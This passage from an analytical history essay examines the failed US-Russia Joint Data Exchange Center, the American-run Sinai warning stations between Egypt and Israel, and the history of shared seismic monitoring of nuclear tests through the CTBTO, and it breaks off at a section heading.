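The center was due to start work 365 days after signature, in June 2001, with up to 100 days of equipment testing before phase I. The agreement split the costs equally, put off the question of taxes until the center had a design, and left liability for damage to the Joint Commission. This created an obstacle, because construction, apart from design work, could not begin until the liability terms were in force.

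The United States and Russia never agreed on taxes and liability. *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* (Bleek 2001) reports that Russia wanted the American contractors renovating the kindergarten to pay import duties and taxes, and refused to shield them from liability. American officials said they did not want to set a precedent that could cause trouble elsewhere (Fox News 2001). Admiral James Ellis, an American commander, also listed cost sharing among the open issues, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. The tax dispute was also a dispute over cost sharing, because paying Russian duty on American equipment would have raised the American share above half, with the excess going to the Russian treasury.

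George W. Bush took office in January 2001, a month after Albright and Ivanov had signed their memorandum, and his administration put the agreement under review. That spring an official still hoped to settle the tax and liability questions before Bush met Putin in June and to open the center by the end of the year. Steinbruner found no sign that the two presidents tried to resolve the contentious details at that meeting. The building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, and local teenagers reportedly drank there. Later in 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said that testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the governments resolved their differences within two months. The governments missed that deadline. In a joint declaration in May 2002, Bush and Putin said they intended to bring the center into operation, but it never opened.

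The best record of a serious attempt to open the center is a leaked American cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). In June 2007, officials from the two countries had discussed using an existing plutonium disposal agreement as a model for liability. The Americans handed over a draft in May 2008, and lawyers from both governments spent 25 June working on it in Moscow.

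The Russian lawyers could not see what there was to be liable for, and their leader, Alexander Bavykin, asked what kind of damage the Americans had in mind. The Americans gave the examples of a drunken visitor smashing the computers, an accident in the parking lot, and a design fault that makes a terrorist attack on the building worse for its neighbors. By the end of the day the Russians had provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other and that American government staff would have limited protection. They would not protect American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and be subject to Russian law like anyone else. Bavykin said that his ministry could not defend immunity for private firms before the Russian parliament.

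A Russian colonel wanted to change "any" equipment to "necessary" equipment in the draft's tax exemption, and he referred the other tax questions to the finance ministry. The Americans suggested another meeting in Moscow in early August. Russia went to war with Georgia on 8 August. Washington did not send the cable to its Moscow embassy until 22 September, and the text still described the Pentagon's study of the contractor question as forthcoming.

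In July 2009 Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev said that their experts were stepping up talks on establishing the center. The agreement's ten-year term was due to end in June 2010 unless both sides extended it, and the center in Moscow had still not opened by then. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center*, a guide to the archive's papers on the subject, nevertheless describes the center as open and staffed 24 hours a day.

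The documents partly support the explanation that legal details stopped the project. The same two disputes appear in both 2001 and 2008, and the agreement barred construction until the governments had resolved one of them. The disputes also mattered beyond the center, because the United States was paying for large programs to secure Russian nuclear weapons and materials, and accepting a tax on one project could have led to taxes on others.

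The evidence is stronger for the other explanation, that neither government wanted the center enough to settle the details. In June 2000 the Pentagon put the cost at $7 million. Even a 30 percent tax on all of it would have come to about $2 million, which either government could have paid. In 2006 the two countries also settled a harder version of the liability problem, for plutonium, where an accident could have been far worse. The Colorado room was ready a little over three months after the ministers signed, although it was on an American base, where no Russian tax applied, and had a fixed deadline.

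Both governments' behavior outside the legal talks points to the same conclusion. Forden and colleagues reported that the United States canceled a joint research project on warning satellites in March 1999, for unclear reasons. The United States offered to help with two Russian radars, but both faced south, and the dangerous gaps in coverage were over the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia refused to put its data on the Colorado screens. It also suspended its part in the work because of the Kosovo war, even though its warning system would have benefited most.

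In calm years few people in either capital felt any urgency, and when relations soured the work stopped. The project stalled over taxes and the liability clause, but low interest better explains why it stayed stalled for a decade.

### Would American data have helped?

How much the failure to open the center mattered depends on whether it could have helped a Russian officer with minutes to decide. Podvig (2006) estimated the warning times in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*. Russian submarines did not patrol close to the American coast, so their missiles would take about 25 minutes to arrive. American submarines can fire from much nearer to Russia, and their missiles would reach Moscow in 15 minutes or less. In most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about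 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from a second source until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

American satellites cover the oceans that Russian satellites could not see, so in principle their data would have filled the worst gap in Russian coverage. In a false alarm, however, the American display would stay blank, and a Russian officer could take little reassurance from that until the time for a report had passed. If reports normally took two minutes to arrive, he would have to wait at least that long and then pass the news up his own chain of command. The agreement set no limit in minutes, and its phrase "if possible" allowed longer delays.

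Geoffrey Forden, who worked on Russian early warning at the Congressional Budget Office and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the center's most persistent critic. The Cato Institute's summary of his 2001 paper calls the center "inherently ineffective" because the Russians might not believe American data. This is the problem of the falsified feed from the first section, and it is worst in a crisis. Forden thought such centers could work better for China, India and Pakistan, because the United States and Russia would supply the data and neither would be a party to the conflict.

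Steinbruner thought that on a normal day the center would make it easy to establish that no attack was under way. In a confrontation, however, Russian commanders would fear a sudden strike on forces that they could save only by launching quickly, and the limits on the data might then cause suspicion instead of reassurance. He feared that a center that had worked well for years would fail in such a crisis.

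He complained that the reports would be too crude to give commanders the size and targets of an attack. Those details matter in a real attack, but in a false alarm even a rounded report can show that nothing has been launched. His complaint that the reports carried no margins of error is more serious. If a Russian radar tracks a rocket on a slightly different course from the one on the American display, the officers need margins of error to tell whether they are looking at one rocket or two.

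Steinbruner's remedy was for the United States and Russia to simultaneously share the full output of their sensors and the software that interprets it, so that neither side could deceive the other. He admitted that the United States would lose the ability to surprise Russia, but he thought the exchange worthwhile. He did not expect either country's bureaucracy to attempt it.

The proposal also has a technical weakness because it would make the two warning systems less independent of each other. If both countries ran the same data through the same software, one programming error would mislead both at once. Sharing the raw data and interpreting it separately would deal with deception and keep some independence.

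As a compromise, some Russian specialists suggested starting with detailed data on other countries of mutual concern, such as Iran. They reasoned that Washington would be more forthcoming about Iranian launches than about the routes its own missiles would take. Steinbruner thought the reasoning hard to fault, but he pointed out that the same satellites watch Iran and the Atlantic, so precise data on one would show how well they monitor the other.

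The alternative to sharing warning data was to help Russia detect missile launches itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998), published the day after the summit announcement, estimated that Russia's satellites watched the American missile fields for less than 17 hours a day. It set out five ways to help. A 1999 Congressional Budget Office letter to the Senate's Democratic leader added a sixth, launching six of the seven satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground.

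| Option | Cost to the United States | How soon it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send Russia filtered American data | $5 million | About a year |
| Let Russia buy Western sensors and processors | $1 million | Within five years, if Russia found the money |
| Also pay the Russian scientists | $60 million | Within five years |
| Pay for the satellites and their launch as well | $1,340 million | As fast as money could make it |
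| Fund joint research on the next generation | $190 million | After more than ten years |
| Launch six finished Russian satellites | About $200 million | One launch every six months |

The Budget Office found that options that worked more quickly generally gave Russia less control over the results, and so less confidence in them. The last option was an exception because Russia had designed and built the satellites itself. The satellites would have watched only the missile fields on American soil. Russian officials told the Budget Office that this was enough, because their doctrine required signs of a massive attack, including launches from those fields, before Russia would fire on warning alone. Critics replied that future treaties might move most American warheads to submarines, in which case the rule would make no sense.

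On these figures, the finished satellites look like the best purchase. They would have cost nearly thirty times as much as the center, but Russian officers would have trusted them. However, launching them all would have taken about two and a half years, and they would not have helped with submarines.

Podvig rejects the idea of improving Russian warning from outside, although he and Forden co-wrote the 2000 article that listed ways to do it. By 2005, in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, he had concluded that the Russian system "is broken, so don't fix it". The decline had been gradual, and Russian officers knew how little their system could do. In peacetime, he argues, they did not rely on it to launch missiles. Soviet planners had assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, which would give them time to raise readiness and disperse their forces. A sudden repair would make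 officers trust the system before they had experienced its faults.

He makes the same case against shared data, arguing that every new link gives a complicated system more ways to go wrong. He expects the center would run into trouble in the situation it was built for, when one side's sensors indicated an attack and the other's did not. He concedes that the center would probably have helped in January 1995 but doubts it would help in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to question the other's information.

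Podvig concludes that the better American system may not be the safer one, because its crews would be less likely to question it. The history of false alarms gives this view some support. American satellites showed that the 1979 alarm was false, while similar Soviet alarms were recognized as false mainly because operators doubted their equipment. But there are only a few such cases, and the Norwegian alarm counts partly against his view, since Russian satellites probably helped to resolve it.

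Podvig's argument is weakest on crises. He accepts that Russia could shift to launching on warning in a crisis, and that its warning system exists mainly for this. An officer who has to judge a warning at that point is better off with a system that detects more. Podvig answers that governments enter crises deliberately and should accept the risks, but this overlooks how little a government controls once a crisis has begun, including what appears on the other side's radar. He also says that faith in good warning might tempt governments into more crises, which is possible, though he gives no evidence for it.

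Podvig wants to take missiles off high alert, so that no alarm, true or false, can lead to a launch within minutes. A popular proposal at the time was to keep only about 500 warheads on each side ready to fire. He modeled an American first strike against such a force and found that fewer Russian missiles would survive than with the forces of 2005, so Russia would have as much reason as before to launch quickly. He would instead take all the missiles off alert in secret. Bombers on both sides were already off alert, and he counts submarines on patrol as off alert too, so the change would mainly affect land-based missiles.

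The plan is unusual because it would keep the missiles' alert status secret. Steinbruner also wanted forces taken off constant alert, but he would have had each side monitor the other's missiles to check. Podvig replies that visible measures could start a race to restore readiness in a crisis. If the missiles' status is hidden, an attacker can never be sure that they are off alert, so deterrence holds. Missiles that cannot fire quickly are safe from a false alarm even if the rival cannot see that they are off alert.

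This answer seems right about accidents. The plan also needs no treaty, building or tax exemption, so it would have avoided the obstacles that stopped the Moscow center. But Podvig admitted in 2005 that the plan lacked strong institutional support in either country. Secrecy makes that problem worse, because if a government permanently put its missiles back on alert, neither its rival nor its own public would know.

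## American-run warning stations between Egypt and Israel

In 1975, two years after a war, Egypt and Israel agreed to let American civilians watch the ground between their armies and report any military movement to both sides at once. The Joint Data Exchange Center had no such outside operator, so American and Russian officers would have had to trust each other's data. Egypt and Israel trusted each other even less. Their system operated from February 1976 to January 1980.

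### Why both sides accepted Americans

Large mechanized forces need two mountain passes in the western Sinai, the Giddi and the Mitla, to cross the peninsula. Israel captured the passes in 1967 and built an electronic listening station at the western end of the Giddi. After the October 1973 war, Egypt wanted Israel out of the passes, but Israel feared losing warning time. Shimon Peres, its defense minister, said Israel needed twelve hours of warning and would have only six under the terms proposed in March 1975.

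Israel also doubted that United Nations troops would stay. In 1967 Egypt had asked the UN to withdraw its observers from the Sinai, and war began soon after they left. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a State Department history that the CIA later released, Israel therefore suggested that the United States run a warning system in the passes. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, agreed on condition that Egypt get its own listening station facing the Israeli lines. The United States paid $13 million for it. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state who negotiated the deal, said afterwards that his government was "not particularly anxious to play this role".

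The agreement, signed on 4 September 1975 and reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975), guarded against a repeat of 1967. The United States could withdraw its staff only if it judged them to be in danger or no longer needed. It promised to leave if both governments asked, but a request from one did not oblige it to. American staff were also immune from local taxes, customs and lawsuits. Lawyers for the Moscow center were still arguing over similar questions in 2008.

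### Who watched what

About 4,000 UN troops controlled a buffer zone, up to about 55 kilometers wide, between the two armies. Egypt and Israel could each keep no more than 8,000 soldiers and 75 tanks in a strip on their own side of it. Several parties monitored these areas.

| Part of the system | Run by | What it covered | Who got the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance station, west end of the Giddi Pass | Israel | Egyptian forces | Israel |
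| Surveillance station, east end of the Giddi Pass | Egypt | Israeli forces | Egypt |
| Three watch stations and four sensor fields | American civilians | Entrances to both passes | Egypt, Israel and the UN |
| Photographic flights every 7 to 10 days | United States | Buffer zone and the strips beside it | Egypt, Israel and the UN |
| Patrols, checkpoints and inspections | United Nations | Buffer zone and the strips beside it | Joint Commission of Egypt and Israel |

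The two national stations, each allowed up to 250 staff, gave strategic warning by monitoring areas deep in the other side's territory for signs that an army was preparing to move. The Americans gave tactical warning of forces entering the passes or about to enter them. The agreement provided for three sensor fields, but the Americans installed four, one at each end of each pass.

The Americans also checked that the national stations were only listening posts. An American officer lived at the gate of each one alongside an Egyptian or Israeli counterpart and counted the people, vehicles and weapons going in and out. Inspectors could walk through the whole site but had no authority to assess the listening equipment, which both countries kept secret. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), a study for the US Sandia National Laboratories, reports that members of the mission thought Israel had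 probably removed its most sensitive equipment before the inspections began. If so, Israel gave up some of its capability even though the inspectors came from a friendly country.

### From sensor to teletype

The Americans buried or mounted between 200 and 300 sensors, many of them of types that US forces had used in Vietnam. The most common type detected ground vibrations from vehicles up to 500 meters away or people up to 50 meters away. Technicians set these sensors in rows of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle set off the more distant sensors as well as the near ones, so the pattern roughly indicated its weight.

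Each sensor sent a radio signal to a watch station, where two technicians read it off a paper chart and looked for the cause through binoculars, a telescope or a night-vision device. If they could not identify it, the UN sent a patrol. When they saw an unauthorized movement, they told the State Department duty officer at the base camp, who sent the same teletype message to the Israeli government, the Egyptian defense ministry and the UN commands. The written record reduced the chance of a misunderstanding.

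The agreement required these reports "immediately", and according to Vannoni they could arrive within five minutes. That was fast enough to warn of an armored column, which would need hours to become a threat. Five minutes would be a third of the warning time in a missile attack on Moscow from nearby submarines.

Egypt and Israel received the Americans' conclusions but not the sensor readings, so the system was closer to third-party reporting than to data sharing. The mission destroyed its paper charts after 30 days unless an incident was still open. But the sensors transmitted without encryption, so either army could presumably have intercepted the readings.

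The sensors registered about 200 events a day, almost all of them permitted traffic, wildlife, low-flying aircraft or nomads. *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, Torgerson's press report from December 1976, describes an official showing him the mark a camel's tread made on the chart. Rodents chewed the electrical connectors for the salt in the technicians' dried sweat until the technicians started wearing gloves. At that rate, the sensors would have registered about 287,000 events over the system's 1,433 days. The mission reported 90 violations in that time, none of them an attack.

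An automatic alarm for every event would have sounded about every seven minutes, and the two governments would soon have ignored it. Technicians made the system usable by watching with the naked eye and binoculars. UN checkpoints helped by telling the mission which vehicles to expect, which served the same purpose as a launch notification.

### Ninety violations

On the mission's first day of operation, 22 February 1976, its director found several forbidden weapons at the Israeli station. Israel had removed them by a second inspection three days later. Vannoni counts 90 violations reported from then until January 1980: 67 by Israel, 2 by Egypt, 19 by unidentified aircraft and 2 by unidentified people. He describes them all as minor. The Joint Commission, in which Egyptian and Israeli officers met every month under a UN chairman, settled all of them.

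The imbalance in violations is less damning for Israel than it looks. The eastern sensor fields lay at the edge of the Israeli zone, while the western ones were well away from the Egyptian lines, and in the early days nobody had marked the boundaries clearly. Former operators also told stories of both sides breaking the rules on purpose to see whether the Americans would notice and report fairly.

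In an October 1977 report to Congress, President Carter counted some 40 intrusions since the start and saw no hostile purpose in any of them. In his next report, *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, he reported another 22 in six months, all unauthorized flights. Both reports are in the Jewish Virtual Library. If Carter and Vannoni were counting the same things, fewer than 30 followed in the last 21 months or so.

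The mission's most useful reports may have concerned events that were not violations. Early on, Israeli soldiers practiced with small arms and Egyptian builders blasted rock for their new station, and each time the other side feared that fighting had resumed. The mission quickly explained what had happened. Vannoni, drawing on a 1976 magazine report, thinks these explanations averted potentially serious incidents. Nobody can know whether either army would have reacted, but these are the clearest cases in which the system corrected a false alarm.

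The mission had about 160 American staff in 1978, under a ceiling of 200. Only 34 of them ran the watch stations and sensors. The rest maintained the camp, which was housed in concrete rooms first made for a Florida motel. Congress, wary after Vietnam, did not want American soldiers there, so all but 22 of the staff worked for E-Systems, a Texas electronics company. The operation in the passes cost $92.7 million, or roughly $1 million for each violation it reported.

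### Presence or sensors

That price makes little sense if the purpose was to detect vehicles. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) that the mission met the terms of the agreement. But the Defense Department had advised from the outset that the sensor fields could run remotely, without watch stations and with far fewer people. In a passage that Vannoni quotes, the GAO concluded that the surveillance and reporting were "of secondary importance to the actual American presence in the area".

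Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, wrote in his memoirs that the Americans added very little security, covered a tiny part of the desert and used old-fashioned equipment. Vannoni answers that the passes were the part that mattered, and that both armies could understand and trust simple equipment, whereas they might have suspected that advanced sensors were being used for spying. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Siilasvuo was defending his own force and Vannoni worked at a center that promotes monitoring technology. Vannoni's argument is stronger on location and equipment. But Siilasvuo also accepted that the American presence strongly discouraged either side from attacking, a view shared by the auditors, who had no stake in the dispute.

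The Americans could not have stopped an attack. Time magazine noted when they arrived that 170 people in orange uniforms could hardly halt an armored column. But an attacker would have had to drive past them or harm them, and it needed American help. It could have pressed the Americans to leave first, but that would have warned its enemy.

American reporting also reduced the risk of falsified data, because the sender was not the suspected attacker. Egypt still had some reason to doubt American neutrality, since the United States armed Israel. The mission therefore tried to treat the two sides identically, a rule its staff called symmetry. The director's family lived in Cairo and his deputy's in Jerusalem. Before the system opened, Israel asked the Americans to move the western sensor fields a few kilometers further west, which would have given it earlier warning. The Americans refused because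 the two sides had already agreed on the locations. Each country also had its own listening station, but Vannoni points out that neither station could see into the Mitla Pass and that both had only a limited view of the Giddi.

Congress kept asking whether other nationalities could replace some of the Americans. When the mission's Washington director put the question to Egypt and Israel in April 1977, both refused. According to the State Department history, they told him the mission had succeeded in good part because it was wholly American.

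### What the system depended on

The 1975 agreement had removed both armies from the passes before the Americans began work, so any military vehicle there was suspicious and the mission rarely had to judge intentions. The location also helped, because the dry, sandy soil carried vibrations so well that the sensors outperformed their specifications, few people lived nearby, and a large force had to use one of two roads. In farmland with ordinary traffic, the same equipment would have recorded far more events, including far more doubtful ones.

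Both governments also needed the United States. Sadat had fallen out with the Soviet Union and hoped to recover Egypt's territory with American support and without another war. Israel relied on the United States for weapons and obtained American assurances about its oil supply in the same negotiations. A government that deceived or expelled the Americans would have lost this support as well as the warning system.

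Neither side wanted to attack. Vannoni calls the monitoring a major contributor to the peace treaty of March 1979, and it probably did make withdrawal easier to justify in Israel. But Itshak Lederman, an Israeli officer who studied the arrangement for his doctorate, concluded that the political interests of the signatories mattered most, and the record fits his view better. Neither government tried to mislead the monitors before an attack during the four years of operation, so the record doesn't show how the system would have performed in that case.

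### After the treaty

The treaty committed Israel to leave the Sinai in stages by April 1982. The UN was supposed to monitor the process, but the Soviet Union blocked an extension of the UN force's mandate in July 1979, and Egypt and Israel asked the Americans to do it instead. The mission shut down its sensors in the passes on 25 January 1980. Its new task, according to a later GAO report, was to verify troop and weapon levels across much of the peninsula and at four Israeli technical sites. Teams of two Americans and one officer from the country under inspection counted soldiers and equipment by hand and recorded only 29 minor violations.

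In 1982 the Multinational Force and Observers, which is independent of the UN, took over. It still depended on Washington, which helped recruit its members and supplied an infantry battalion. Almost four decades later, the Washington Institute's *Avoiding an Epic Mistake* warned that a Pentagon review under Defense Secretary Mark Esper could end the American contribution. The review reflected Esper's wish to concentrate American forces on competition with Russia and China, not a quarrel between Egypt and Israel.

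### Rivals without a patron

Vannoni suggests that the Sinai arrangement has lessons for the Indian subcontinent, Latin America and northeast Asia. It could suit neighbors that face each other across a defined strip of land and both want the same outsider involved, which is a hard condition to meet. Forden's idea of American and Russian warning centers for China, India and Pakistan also depends on rivals wanting the same outsider.

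The United States, Russia and China have no such outsider. No other state has the means to watch all their missile forces, and none could impose serious consequences on them for deceiving it. A UN operator would not solve the problem, because each of the three can veto a Security Council mandate. In 1979, Soviet opposition was enough to end a monitoring force that both Egypt and Israel wanted.

Two rivals could adopt parts of the arrangement without a patron, however. They could meet every month to settle minor complaints before they reached ministers, as the Joint Commission did. They could use simple sensors that both sides understand and send identical written reports to both capitals. Each could also keep its own warning system secret while letting the other check that a site held no weapons. These measures would help most with false alarms like those from rifle practice and rock blasting,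 when the side that caused the alarm wants the truth known. They would help much less against a government preparing to attack, a threat for which Egypt and Israel had relied on the Americans.

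## Shared monitoring of nuclear tests

The nuclear powers have pooled data on one another's bomb tests even without an outsider like the one in the Sinai. Instruments around the world send their readings to a center in Vienna, which passes them on to governments, including some that accuse each other of cheating. An underground explosion sends out waves that other countries can record on their own soil, so no state can withhold all the evidence. Small explosions are hard to tell from the thousands of earthquakes that resemble them.

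### The Geneva experts of 1958

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree first on how to detect violations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter, but he gave way in May. Experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

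They had little trouble detecting explosions in the air or the sea, whose sound waves and radioactive debris travel far. For deep underground explosions they could use only seismic waves, and they had data from a single test, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, which yielded 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). They accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station first moves up, while an earthquake makes it move down first at some stations. The method needs a clear first movement at about five stations, so identifying smaller explosions requires a denser network.

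Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the experts agreed on the number of monitoring posts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides accepted this. The unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100, would need inspection on the ground.

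Herbert Scoville's account of the conference, which the CIA later released, describes Western scientists persuading the Soviets with evidence. In a dispute over how far sound waves from an explosion carry, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 past observations, and the Soviets accepted the result with minor changes. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville lists three major Soviet concessions: foreign observers on flights that sample the air over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, and inspection in principle. Many of the American delegates arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville changed his mind, partly because the Soviets kept pressing for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would hardly want.

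The experts left open which suspicious events would be inspected. The West wanted to inspect all of them, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

### New data and lost trust

In October 1958 the United States carried out another test series in Nevada, Hardtack II, which included seven or eight underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, given the new readings, the agreed network would identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kilotons upward. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

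The Soviet delegation refused for months to consider the data. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, wrote that January that the Soviets were "very suspicious of our motives". His letter, circulated with Bromley Smith's *Note From Smith to Gray*, proposed joint test explosions and sharing a panel's ideas for improving the network. The suspicion had some basis. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Herter agreed at the meeting where Eisenhower's science adviser presented the new data that if the talks had to fail, failing over controls would look far better than failing over disarmament. Bad news about controls was therefore politically convenient, though this does not show that anyone altered the figures.

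Another American finding did more damage. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, an effect known as decoupling. Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory and favored a test ban, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". Presenting it implied that the US government thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale.

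Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Kai-Henrik Barth, a historian of science, read the transcripts. Each scientist's position matched his nationality, Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. No Soviet expert defended the American seismograph and no American criticized it. The quarrel over numbers turned on which readings to count. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometers from their source, a region called the shadow zone. The Americans included readings from there and the Soviets threw them out. The two sides therefore drew different lines relating magnitude M, the logarithmic scale of seismic strength, to yield Y in kilotons:

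American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists established decades later for Nevada (M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y) and for the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk (M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y). The table shows the magnitude each formula predicts.

| Yield | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Nevada, later | Semipalatinsk, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
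| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For a one-kiloton blast in Nevada, the later figure is almost exactly midway between the two. The rock at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves so well that explosions there look larger than even the Soviets had claimed.

The choice of formula mattered because small earthquakes are common. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviets 7,400 and finally 3,000. Seismologists today count about 7,500 a year of magnitude 4 or more. Earthquakes usually become ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, which implies about 9,000 a year above the later Nevada figure. The 1958 estimate was therefore close, and both sides' revisions were less accurate.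 Romney had estimated 100 to 500 confusing events in the Soviet Union and China, but the number turned out to be approximately zero.

The 1959 meeting ended without a joint statement, and each delegation attached its own views to a common report. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground testing legal, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

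According to Richards and Zavales, the trouble arose because governments asked scientists to settle a technical question and a political one in a single agreed text. The scientists had to estimate how many events a network would miss and also decide whether that number was acceptable.

### Exchanging data before a treaty

Swedish defense researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional conferences would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a standing body, and in July 1976 the disarmament forum in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked until 1996. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral countries, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who took part from the start, tells its history in a 2025 lecture (Console, *The GSE Story*).

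The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time, frequency and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a country would send only when another asked about an event of particular interest. In early trials, analysts read the traces by eye and sent the summaries by telex over the network that weather services used.

The group ran three worldwide trials, using mostly ordinary earthquakes. In the first, in 1984, participants exchanged only Level I data. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, and experimental centers in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, processed the same data. The third began in 1995 with a single prototype center in Arlington, and more than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The prototype ran until February 2000, and its software went to Vienna.

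The first trial took place a year after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. It could go ahead despite the tension because governments had to concede very little. They did not have to admit foreigners to test sites or agree on what had caused a seismic event, and earthquake data had no obvious military value.

Direct access to the test sites came through a private agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In late May 1986 the Soviet authorities approved three monitoring stations around Semipalatinsk under the agreement. By mid-July American seismologists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Soviet and American scientists staffed the stations together, and in September 1987 they set off three chemical explosions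 nearby to measure how well the instruments worked. The first station was installed less than two months after approval, whereas the missile-warning center in Moscow stalled permanently over its tax and liability clauses.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that, according to a leading Soviet scientist, the authorities had approved the project to convince skeptics that a test ban was verifiable. The Soviet Union said it had suspended its own tests at the time, so it gave up little by allowing instruments beside its main test site. Still, the stations showed that Moscow would tolerate Americans recording there, which had seemed out of reach in 1958.

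That August, a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, raised suspicion that the country had broken its testing moratorium. Recordings from nearby were inconclusive, but Peter Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations later identified the tremor as an earthquake.

Government negotiators, meanwhile, repeated some of the mistakes of 1959. From 1982 to 1990, Washington and Moscow renegotiated how to verify compliance with two older treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American measurements and then called that uncertainty a fatal flaw of seismic monitoring.

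### From sensor to bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of every size. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not yet done so. A preparatory organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, has nevertheless built the treaty's monitoring system and runs it. As of 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026).

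The system uses four kinds of sensors. Seismic stations record ground movement, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The main seismic stations send their readings to Vienna continuously, and auxiliary stations send theirs on request. Daily data traffic has grown from 3.1 megabytes in the 1991 trial to about 36 gigabytes.

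Computers at the data center pick out signals and work out which ones came from the same event. It is easy to attribute a signal to the wrong event, especially with only one recording. In 1958, scientists protested the US Atomic Energy Commission's claim that instruments had detected the Rainier test only out to 400 kilometers. The commission then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers based on one recording from Alaska, but that recording contained numerous blips of similar size within 24 hours and could not show which of them, if any, came from Rainier. Recordings from several stations can identify the right signals if their arrival times all fit the same place and time.

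The computers publish automatic event lists, which analysts check and correct to produce a reviewed bulletin. The Arlington prototype's reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events in about five years, or more than fifty a day. Screening then sets aside events that are very unlikely to be explosions, such as earthquakes far deeper than anyone can drill. The Soviet delegation proposed depth as a criterion in 1959. The treaty's protocol also lets a government have the center apply screening criteria that the government chooses.

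The center supplies recordings, bulletins and screening results, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This avoids the dispute of 1959, because governments can use the common data without first accepting a common conclusion. As a result, the system cannot rule that a state has conducted a test.

### Six North Korean tests

North Korea has carried out six declared nuclear tests, the first in 2006 and the last in September 2017, and the network detected all six. The organization says it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The 1958 system was meant to detect explosions of five kilotons, ten times as large. The six detections are good evidence that the network works, but only for a country that announced its tests and made no apparent effort to muffle them.

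Early readings differed on a smaller seismic event in North Korea later in September 2017. China's earthquake agency reported a magnitude 3.4 "suspected explosion," while a South Korean weather official thought it was a natural quake. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the treaty organization, said it had found two events, probably not man-made, that resembled a collapse recorded minutes after the sixth test (The Jerusalem Post, *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*). China, the government closest to North Korea, gave the most alarming of the three readings, so nationality did not predict the answer as it had in 1959.

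### The tremor of 22 June 2020

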